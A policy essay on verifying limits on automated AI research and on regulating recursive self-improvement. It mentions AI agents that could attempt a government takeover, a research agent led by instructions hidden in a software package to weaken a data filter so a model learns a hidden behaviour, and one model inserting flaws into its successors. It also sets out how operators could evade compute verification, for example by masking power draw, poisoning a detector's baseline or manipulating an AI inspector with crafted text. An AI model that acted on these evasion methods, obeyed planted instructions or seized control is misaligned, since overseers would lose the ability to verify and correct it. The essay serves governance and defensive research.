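Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. The operator declares that the site only serves customers, but 5% of the chips are used for automated research. Of these 5,000 chips, 4,000 run research agents and 1,000 run the agents' experiments.

If each accelerator does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the 1,000 experiment chips do about 3.5 × 10^22 operations a day, enough for a hundred experiments of 3.5 × 10^20 operations each. A single training run of 10^26 operations, the level at which the US state laws start to apply, would keep the same chips busy for almost eight years. The operator can therefore do a lot of research without going near a threshold meant for large training runs.

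### Counting chips and their hours

An agreement would probably start with a register of chips. IFP wants the US export control agency to build one from chipmakers' sales records, and wants Congress to require technology that verifies where each chip is. A register would make it harder to build a large secret data centre, but smugglers can still move chips and a developer can rent them abroad. IFP notes the White House's claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

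*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes "compute accounting", a way to verify how chips are used, which counting them doesn't show. A data centre records its chips' activities and a verifier checks the record. The operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

The example site has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and research uses 120,000 of them. To hide the research, the operator can record those hours as customer work or idle time. The record alone would not reveal the deception, but the operator would have to make a specific false claim that can be checked by other methods.

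### Network and power monitoring

Network taps copy or inspect the data that passes between chips, or in and out of a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for verifiers to examine later. The device would provide evidence of how a site uses its chips, but someone would still have to determine whether the declared work was allowed.

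At the example site, an experiment spread over several servers would produce traffic that looks like training, but the traffic from one that fits inside a single server might never cross a tap. The agents' traffic would mostly look like customers' traffic, except that the agents take requests from the company's own staff and send jobs to the experiment chips. The operator could disguise the staff as customers by routing their requests through a front company. It could also run the experiments at another site, so that no tap at this one would record the jobs arriving. Baker and colleagues add that the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

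Power seems harder to fake because every operation uses energy, but some operations use much more than others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work could go undetected by a trusted power meter. On an Nvidia A100 chip, declared work in one number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. A hidden operation in a lower-energy format used as little as 0.51 picojoules.

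An operator can exploit this by running the declared work cheaply and letting the verifier assume that it was expensive. Each declared operation then frees enough energy for about two hidden ones, since (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.1. The hidden work also has to fit on the chip. If declared work uses a fraction *h* of the chip's capacity, the most that the meter could miss is the smaller of these two amounts:

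- 2.14*h* + 0.26, the limit set by energy, where 0.26 reflects uncertainty about the power the chip draws when idle;
- 2(1 − *h*), the limit set by free capacity, since the chip can run the cheaper format twice as fast.

The two limits meet at *h* = 0.42, where the meter could miss hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is measured in the declared format, which is slower. This is a worst case in which every condition favours the cheater at once, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that still hid at least 41%.

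Giving the verifier much more power, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the same conditions, could reduce the bound to 5.9%. Even if this best case carried over from single chips to a whole site, the meter could not rule out the example operator's hidden research, which is just below the bound at 5%.

### Classifying the work

Power measurements are better at revealing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp put a probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 other programs. From five seconds of data, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. Training was particularly easy to recognise from the moments when the chip updated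 the model.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached a 98% detection rate with readings from the chips' own sensors. But an operator may be able to falsify those readings, and the rate fell to 43% when a light form of fine-tuning was diluted with other work. The same kind of disguise reduced Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate to between 48% and 88%, until they added a second test to detect each update.

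A power meter for the whole site would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts, described in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Operators could hide a run by varying how much work each training step did, but in small-scale tests this required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

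That is good evidence against a secret frontier training run but not against the example site. In the simulation, even a compliant data centre uses 5% of its peak power for small training runs and another 5% for fine-tuning. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm so that this background would rarely trigger it. They tested diluted training runs only down to a 20% share of the power, while the example site's experiments use about 1%.

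Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, learning what the declared work looks like and flagging everything else. On a single H200 GPU, the check caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would receive about 270,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is far too little data to establish the rate, but the calculation shows that a large site would need a much lower rate per chip.

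The check also depends on a recording that contains only the declared work. Kimpson set the alarm level with 340 five-second samples. When he added 18 samples of training, the check no longer detected the best-hidden training run, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. An operator could therefore keep the check from detecting later training by secretly training a model during the recording. Inspectors would need to witness the recording and later run their own training to test whether the alarm still works.

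None of these classifiers is likely to flag the 4,000 chips that run agents. The operator declared that the chips would be used for inference, and they are, so even a perfectly accurate classifier should not flag them.

### Re-running samples of declared work

A verifier can also rerun randomly chosen pieces of declared work and check whether the results match. IFP compares this to a tax audit, which deters cheating even though inspectors don't check every receipt. If the operator invents customer requests to account for the 1,000 experiment chips, 1% of its records are false. A verifier who tests 300 random records then has a 95% chance of picking at least one false one (1 − 0.99^300).

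But the operator could overstate how long real requests took instead of inventing new ones. If every customer request claimed 5.3% more chip time than it used, the work of 95,000 chips would account for the time of 100,000. Each re-run would produce the right answer, so the verifier could detect the fraud only if it knew to within about 5% how efficiently the site should run. Baker and colleagues list such estimates among the unsolved research problems.

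Re-running work also requires a data centre that every party trusts not to leak its models and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Even a perfect re-run would not expose the research agents, because their work is genuine inference and would reproduce correctly. Detecting them would require reading the requests. IFP describes an AI inspector that would examine sensitive data, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory. This is the most promising way to detect the agents, but the operator could try to manipulate the inspector with specially written text, or split a research project into requests that each look harmless. Real customers also ask for help with AI research, so the agreement would have to define which requests it forbids.

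### Inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers

On-site inspectors can count chips, check the seals on meters and interview staff. They can't tell what a chip ran last week unless a trustworthy record exists, and the operator could stop the research before they arrive. Interviews might expose inconsistencies, but Baker and colleagues point out that the value of interviews depends on how well the people involved can lie.

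Intelligence agencies are most useful for finding undeclared sites. IFP wants US agencies to use satellite images, infrared sensors, supply-chain data, intercepted communications and human sources to track foreign computing power, much as they track nuclear material. Satellite images won't show that a known data centre is using 5% of its chips for something else, though an intercepted message might. A government may be unwilling to reveal how it got such evidence, which makes the evidence hard for other countries to check.

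Whistleblowers don't require new technology, and they can report what the work is for, which meters can't measure. Their usefulness depends on their loyalties and on how many people know about the violation. There may be very few such people if AI agents do most of the work.

| Method | Would it notice the agents (4,000 chips)? | Would it notice the experiments (1,000 chips)? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and chip-hour records | No | Not by themselves |
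| Network taps | Only if they trace requests to the company's staff or jobs to the experiments | Probably, if an experiment spans several servers |
| Site power meter | No | No |
| Probe on every chip | No | Probably, among many false alarms |
| Re-running samples | No | Yes if records are invented, but probably not if chip time is slightly overstated |
| AI inspector reading requests | Probably, unless the operator disguises them | Only if it can also read the experiments' code |
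| Site visits | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Possibly | Possibly |

The methods work much better together. An operator that records the experiment chips as idle has to explain the current they draw, and one that records them as serving customers has to produce requests that a verifier can re-run. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification, including security features built into the chips. They also expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The only useful evidence about the agents would come from the content of their requests, the jobs they launch, or people who know about them.

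### A treaty that restricts research

One approach is to forbid so much that verifiers rarely have to judge what a computation is for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team published a draft treaty of this kind in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, whether people or AI systems do it. People could keep using existing models.

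The research ban helps protect the limit on training, which better methods would otherwise make out of date. IFP cites an estimate that developers may be getting at least ten times as much out of their training computation each year.

The main objection is that nobody can reliably verify a ban on research. A new idea needs no data centre, and an early test of it may need only a few chips. Models still in use could also do research through ordinary inference, as they do at the example site.

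Defenders of the treaty can reply that verification doesn't have to detect every idea. A developer gains little from a better training method if it can't test the method at scale or train a large model with it, and large clusters are much easier to find than small experiments. The draft also relies on legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification, so a researcher who violated it would risk prosecution as well as detection.

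This reply is fairly convincing for frontier models but weaker for the research itself. The example site's 1,000 experiment chips could do 10^24 operations in 29 days, so inspectors would have about a month to discover a hidden run before it crossed the treaty's limit. Until then, the operator could accumulate better methods and use them if the treaty collapsed. The team acknowledges that advances in AI could weaken the treaty, and that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist yet.

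### Making the research public

AI 2040, a scenario with a detailed policy plan, recommends a US-China deal called Plan A, which would allow AI research to continue at a regulated pace under "total research transparency". The public could immediately see almost all algorithms, code, experiments and training runs, but model weights and some training data would stay secret.

The plan would divide computing between two kinds of data centre. Inference centres could run only approved models and release only verified model outputs. Training, experiments and the agents that do AI research would have to run in research centres, where American and Chinese monitors would make sure that companies log their activities. Anyone could rent chips there and study the newest models. Outgoing data would be limited to about one megabyte a second and copied to a public database. At that speed, sending out one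 terabyte of stolen model weights would take almost twelve days, even using the entire connection, and the transfer would be publicly visible.

These rules would make the example site much easier to police. Its experiments would involve unapproved models, which an inference centre may not run. Its agents would also be running in a type of centre where they are not allowed, though an inspector would still have to recognise what they were doing. Plan A would let older models serve low-risk requests unrecorded, so an operator might use one to think about AI research unobserved. The operator would then have to test the ideas either in a research centre, where the public would see them, or on hidden chips.

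The main objection to the plan is that publishing algorithms would also help anyone running a secret project. Its designers guess, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% if only auditors and researchers inside a secure boundary could see the work, and 14% if those people could neither leave nor communicate with the outside.

They reply that algorithms are extremely hard to keep secret anyway, and that they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Public evidence would let independent experts check a company's safety claims, instead of relying on officials and the company's own staff. A company would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm if its rivals could copy it the next day.

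The argument about regulation is strong, but the reply also depends on good chip accounting. A secret project that could use published algorithms would need fewer chips to reach the same result, so verifiers would have to find smaller sites. Leading companies would resist losing their commercial secrets, and US officials may not want to give China research it could use against the US. Companies might also avoid studying their models' misbehaviour if they had to publish every embarrassing result.

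The draft treaty seems better suited to governments that trust each other very little, because inspectors could enforce most of it without seeing anyone's algorithms. Plan A would preserve more of the benefits of AI research, but only if both governments accepted far more openness than either has shown.

### The Institute for Progress's verification programme

IFP wants a third option, in which countries limit only the most dangerous research and allow the rest. It warns that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. By optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on this technology. IFP therefore recommends that CAISI and the AI industry lead a new AI Verification Consortium, which would set technical goals, fund research teams and coordinate several projects:

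- shared hardware for testing, because one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal test cluster tens of millions;
- cash prizes for well-defined problems, such as identifying a workload from its power use when the operator is trying to disguise it;
- a contest in which teams with their own small clusters sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching others;
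- a complete pilot data centre that can prove what it is running at a reasonable cost.

IFP also wants research programmes at the National Science Foundation and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The precedent for the DARPA programme is Project Vela, which developed ways to check whether the Soviet Union was complying with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

The cheating contest is probably the most valuable part of the programme. Kimpson, for example, did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, and real states would have strong reasons to adapt. IFP concedes, though, that no contest could match what the best national intelligence services would do.

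Its sample agreements include "only inference is allowed, not pre-training" and a ban on using models for certain virology research. The contest should also include a ban on using inference for AI research, since existing methods handle that case worst. IFP thinks some limits may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as one that allows reinforcement learning only if it makes models better aligned.

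### Where the US-China dialogue stands

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits research, so there is not yet an agreement to verify.

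IFP had suggested two topics for the talks in August. The countries could develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated research, building on the safety commitments that American and Chinese companies signed in Seoul in 2024. They could also start discussing which verification technologies they would accept, and whether they would inspect each other or leave this to a third party.

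Other countries would eventually have to join, because American and Chinese developers both use large numbers of chips abroad. IFP wants the ten members of an international network of national AI institutes to work with similar bodies elsewhere, including in China, on guidelines and verification. Such technical work could begin before governments agree on a limit. A joint test on a small cluster, in which each side tried to hide research from the other, would give negotiators a much better idea of which limits they could enforce.

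## Whether automated AI research should be regulated as a risk of its own

A treaty that limits automated AI research treats the research as dangerous before it has hurt anyone. Legislators who write domestic law have to decide whether to do the same. They could:

- list automated research as a separate risk, beside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control;
- treat it as a risk multiplier, which makes those dangers more likely or brings them closer;
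- regulate only the harms that result, however the research was done.

California's and New York's laws come closest to the multiplier approach, because they cover faster research only if it contributes to one of the incidents they list. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a separate threshold for AI research.

### Earlier dangers and less oversight

IFP describes two ways automated research could cause harm. The research could bring forward dangers that would otherwise have arrived later, perhaps much later. It could also reduce human oversight, which could make known dangers worse or create new ones.

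Earlier arrival matters most where defences take a long time to build. Suppose that at the old pace, a model able to help design a new virus would arrive in 18 months, and countermeasures take 12 months to develop. The defenders would finish six months early. If the pace of AI progress doubles, the model arrives after nine months and the defenders are three months late. AI might speed up the defence too, but clinical trials and manufacturing probably won't go twice as fast. A law triggered by a model passing a test of biological skill would take effect in month nine, but one triggered by the doubling itself could take effect earlier.

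Governments might also fail to notice new threats in time to respond, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). It adds that stolen models could spread dangerous abilities, and that rogue employees or AI agents with misaligned goals could cause harm from inside a company.

Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at CAISI until this year, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to be able to slow down later. He thinks a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. In his view, the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. His forecast may well be wrong. Even so, a law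 that applies only after injuries would not have covered the attack, which caused no known injuries.

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, would go further than reporting or preparation. His September statement, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), calls for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement.

### Power without an accident

A developer could gain a dangerous amount of power from automated research even if its models did exactly what it wanted. IFP worries that a leading company's internal models could become far more capable than the models available to everyone else. The company might then gain great economic power, or a large advantage in hacking or persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative, but points out that companies have often used power imbalances to cause widespread harm.

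*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* extends the worry to military power and nations. It also suggests that the leaders might focus on automating research instead of on uses in the wider economy. AI could then advance rapidly before most of the world knew, because outsiders who judge progress by new products would see little change.

How much the lead grows depends on how quickly competitors get equally good models. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B when A's new models double the pace of its research. If B gets such models three months later, A is still three months ahead after a year, but that lead now equals six months of progress at the old pace. If B never gets them, A's lead after a year equals 15 months of progress at the old pace.

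The multiplier approach works badly in this case because lists of catastrophic risks usually cover attacks and accidents, and there may be neither here. US antitrust law doesn't work well either, because it generally lets a company keep a monopoly it won by building a better product. Legislators could add concentration of power to the list of dangers, but they would then have to decide how much power is too much. It would be easier to require companies to report how far ahead their internal models are.

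Regulation can concentrate power as well. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, warns against a regulator that could be misused to favour a small set of companies. In *Import AI 456*, Jack Clark of Anthropic discusses a proposal for "radical optionality" in AI regulation that raises a similar concern about governments (Clark, 2026). The proposal advises against greatly expanding emergency powers, citing a significant risk that governments will take control of AI development. A government that only receives reports has much less power to misuse than one that can withhold a licence.

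### Speed is not itself an injury

Opponents of a separate category point out that faster research can lead to medicines as easily as weapons. Some also doubt that anything unusual has happened. In June, Marcus objected in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic had demonstrated only faster coding, "entirely under human control".

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop between better AI and faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. As an illustration, if a loop sustains itself when each gain produces another of the same size, then in a loop 5 to 10 times too weak, a 10% improvement would lead to a further 1% to 2%, then much less, for a total of roughly 11% to 12.5%. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

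Both men wrote before METR's November assessment, though a doubling in pace doesn't refute either of them. Their argument works well against a law that presumes an explosion is coming, but less well against reporting duties, because a doubling would leave the defenders in the virus example three months late even if no explosion followed.

Separating automated AI research from ordinary software tools is a more practical problem. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collects definitions that would produce very different laws. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of returns on "cognitive reinvestment", which could come from more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. A statute with that definition might cover a chip designer. In 2014 Nick Bostrom described an AI that designs an improved version of itself, a definition that would leave out almost everything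 companies do today. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, has an initial grant of $875,000 to work on controls for self-improving AI. When it announced the project, there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, later considered how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement.

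### Dean Ball's alternative to standards

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, made one of the more detailed cases against new rules in February 2026. But in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he predicted that companies would automate their research almost entirely out of public view, and he thought this justified targeted policy action whatever the effect on progress.

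Ball objected to imposing safety and security standards at that time. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he wrote that he doubted officials could design standards that improved on what developers already did, and thought such standards would probably make safety worse. He also expected advanced AI to change which standards were technically possible and which were desirable, so a rule written in early 2026 might lock in the wrong practice.

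Ball was more troubled that nobody could check whether developers followed their own safety policies. Within 24 hours of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. Ball took no side, but noted that the only way to settle the dispute was to argue about it online.

He recommended that expert private organisations, overseen by federal agencies, verify developers' claims and publish their findings. They could also report to the government on the effects of automated research on jobs, competition and national security. His model was financial auditing, in which private firms check company accounts against standards that a private body writes under the supervision of a federal regulator. He estimated that these audits cost public companies less than 0.10% of revenue on average. His proposal would not necessarily require a new law,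 because insurers could refuse to cover developers that failed verification.

Ball listed several ways his plan could go wrong. High costs could keep new companies out, the industry could capture its verifiers, the verifiers could lobby for rules that protect established companies, or the process could become box-checking. He also disclosed a small stake in an AI insurance startup that might benefit from the plan.

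The authors Clark discusses support similar ideas but reply that private governance still depends on some technical competence inside the government. That seems right, because an agency must be able to interpret evidence about automated research to tell a rigorous verifier from a lenient one.

Ball's doubts about officials are convincing for detailed technical standards, such as how to test a model for hidden goals, but weaker for simple duties. A regulator can require companies to log what their research agents do without knowing the best way to supervise those agents. Verifying a company's promises also achieves little if the company has promised nothing about automated research.

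### What each side says to the other

In a comment on Ball's February essay, a member of the AI Futures Project broadly agreed with it but said that believers in an intelligence explosion did not think one had begun. He put the overall speed-up from AI at the time below 50%, and expected a dramatic acceleration only at around full automation, which he thought was probably some years away.

METR's November assessment led Lifland and his colleagues to change their forecast. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland, whose median date for an AI that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially pace development if that date was right.

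Ball read the same assessment differently in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it plans and carries out its successor's development on its own. Ironworkers using iron to make more iron and software engineers using software to write software are examples of weak recursion. METR found faster gains on "well-specified" tasks, and Ball suspects that people usually did the specifying. He therefore sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion.

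He opposes a ban on weak recursion partly because it would also prohibit beneficial research. Developers use AI to monitor their agents, improve security and study how models work, and AI that is better at biology could speed up medicine. But he supports laws that keep people in real control of how AI systems are developed, as well as embedded evaluators, incident disclosures and compliance audits. This position goes further than the one he took in February and amounts to a separate legal category for strong recursion.

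The remaining disagreement is largely about timing. Zvi, whose post also covers Ball's essay, thinks strong self-improvement could arrive in 2027 and expects it to begin gradually, with people dropping out of the research as progress speeds up. If so, officials enforcing a law that applies only to strong recursion would need information from the weak stage, or they would learn too late that the change had happened. Embedded evaluators, which Ball supports, could provide that information. The two sides are therefore much closer on disclosure than on bans or pauses.

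### RAND's taxonomy and the agent as an insider

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) classify the different kinds of self-improvement activity in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a study published in October by RAND, a US research organisation. They also propose policies meant to perform well across a range of possible futures. They find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. There is also no systematic reporting on how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

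A July commentary in China's Economic Observer shows how a law could attach duties to such categories. It criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals because they start from model capabilities and catastrophic risks and do not regulate the separate parts of the self-improvement loop.

| Tier | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | No extra restriction |
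| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and logs |
| 3 | Forms hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limits on resources and permissions; compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research process | Special permit and continuous audit |
| 5 | Completes the whole loop | No unsupervised development; international assessment of every experiment |

The commentary also proposes preventing any one system from controlling every step, for example by separating the evaluation of a change from making it. This would restrict OpenAI's practice of having one copy of Astra check another's work. The exemption for ordinary help partly answers the boundary objection, but a large developer would have projects in several tiers at once and could split a tier 4 project into pieces that each looked like tier 2.

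Sarma and colleagues also identify a danger that doesn't depend on how fast research goes. Research agents have insider-level access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models, so anyone who compromises an agent could subtly influence future AI systems. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a software package that lead the agent to alter a data filter, so that the next model learns a hidden behaviour from examples the filter should have removed. A weakness in a widely used model could affect thousands of agents, whereas bribing an engineer gives an attacker only one person's access. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once in August.

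This could happen at a company whose research had not sped up, so it is a good reason to base security duties on what an agent can access. It also doesn't fit neatly into the usual cyber category, which concerns models that carry out attacks, but here the model is the target. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* suggests a useful precedent in financial regulation, which has long required firms to name supervisors for their automated systems. A developer could likewise name a person responsible for each group of research agents.

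### What the choice changes for a developer

The way a law classifies automated research determines which companies it covers and what they have to prove.

| | Separate risk | Risk multiplier | Resulting harms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that pass a set level of automation | Developers whose models could contribute to a listed danger | Anyone who causes the harm, including small developers |
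| When duties begin | At that level, even if the model is never released | When a listed danger becomes foreseeable | Mostly after the harm |
| Evidence needed | Logs, access records, AI's share of the work, human review | A plausible path from the research to a listed danger | Damage and proof of its cause |
| Does showing that no specific harm is likely satisfy the law? | No | Largely, yes | Usually no need to show it in advance |

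The last row would matter for a company in Anthropic's position in July, when its models posed a low catastrophic risk but it might already have crossed its acceleration threshold. A separate category with a similar threshold might have required Anthropic to submit reports and add security despite the low risk, whereas under the multiplier approach it could have pointed to that low risk and done little more.

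A law that covered only the harms resulting from automated AI research would avoid arguments about how to define such research, but it could leave victims with a case they cannot prove. Suppose model A inserts a flaw into model B, which passes it on to model C, and C damages a hospital network two years later. The victims would have to trace the flaw back through two generations of research, and the law would not have required anyone to keep the logs they would need.

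Company directors would still have some duties before any harm occurs. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) argues that boards of companies that use recursive self-improvement already risk liability under Delaware's duty of oversight, which developed from the 1996 *Caremark* case. Shareholders can sue directors who fail in bad faith to monitor serious risks to the company. But these suits are hard to win, and any damages normally go to the company, so they are a poor way to protect the public.

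Legislators can set different thresholds for different duties. Logging, access controls and confidential reports impose a relatively small burden and are useful even if research never speeds up, so a set level of automation is enough to justify them. An order to stop or slow research is far more burdensome and could delay medicines or safety work, so a regulator should have to show a plausible path to serious harm before issuing one. If the company alone holds the evidence, the law could presume such a path above a high level of automation and let the company rebut the presumption with its logs.
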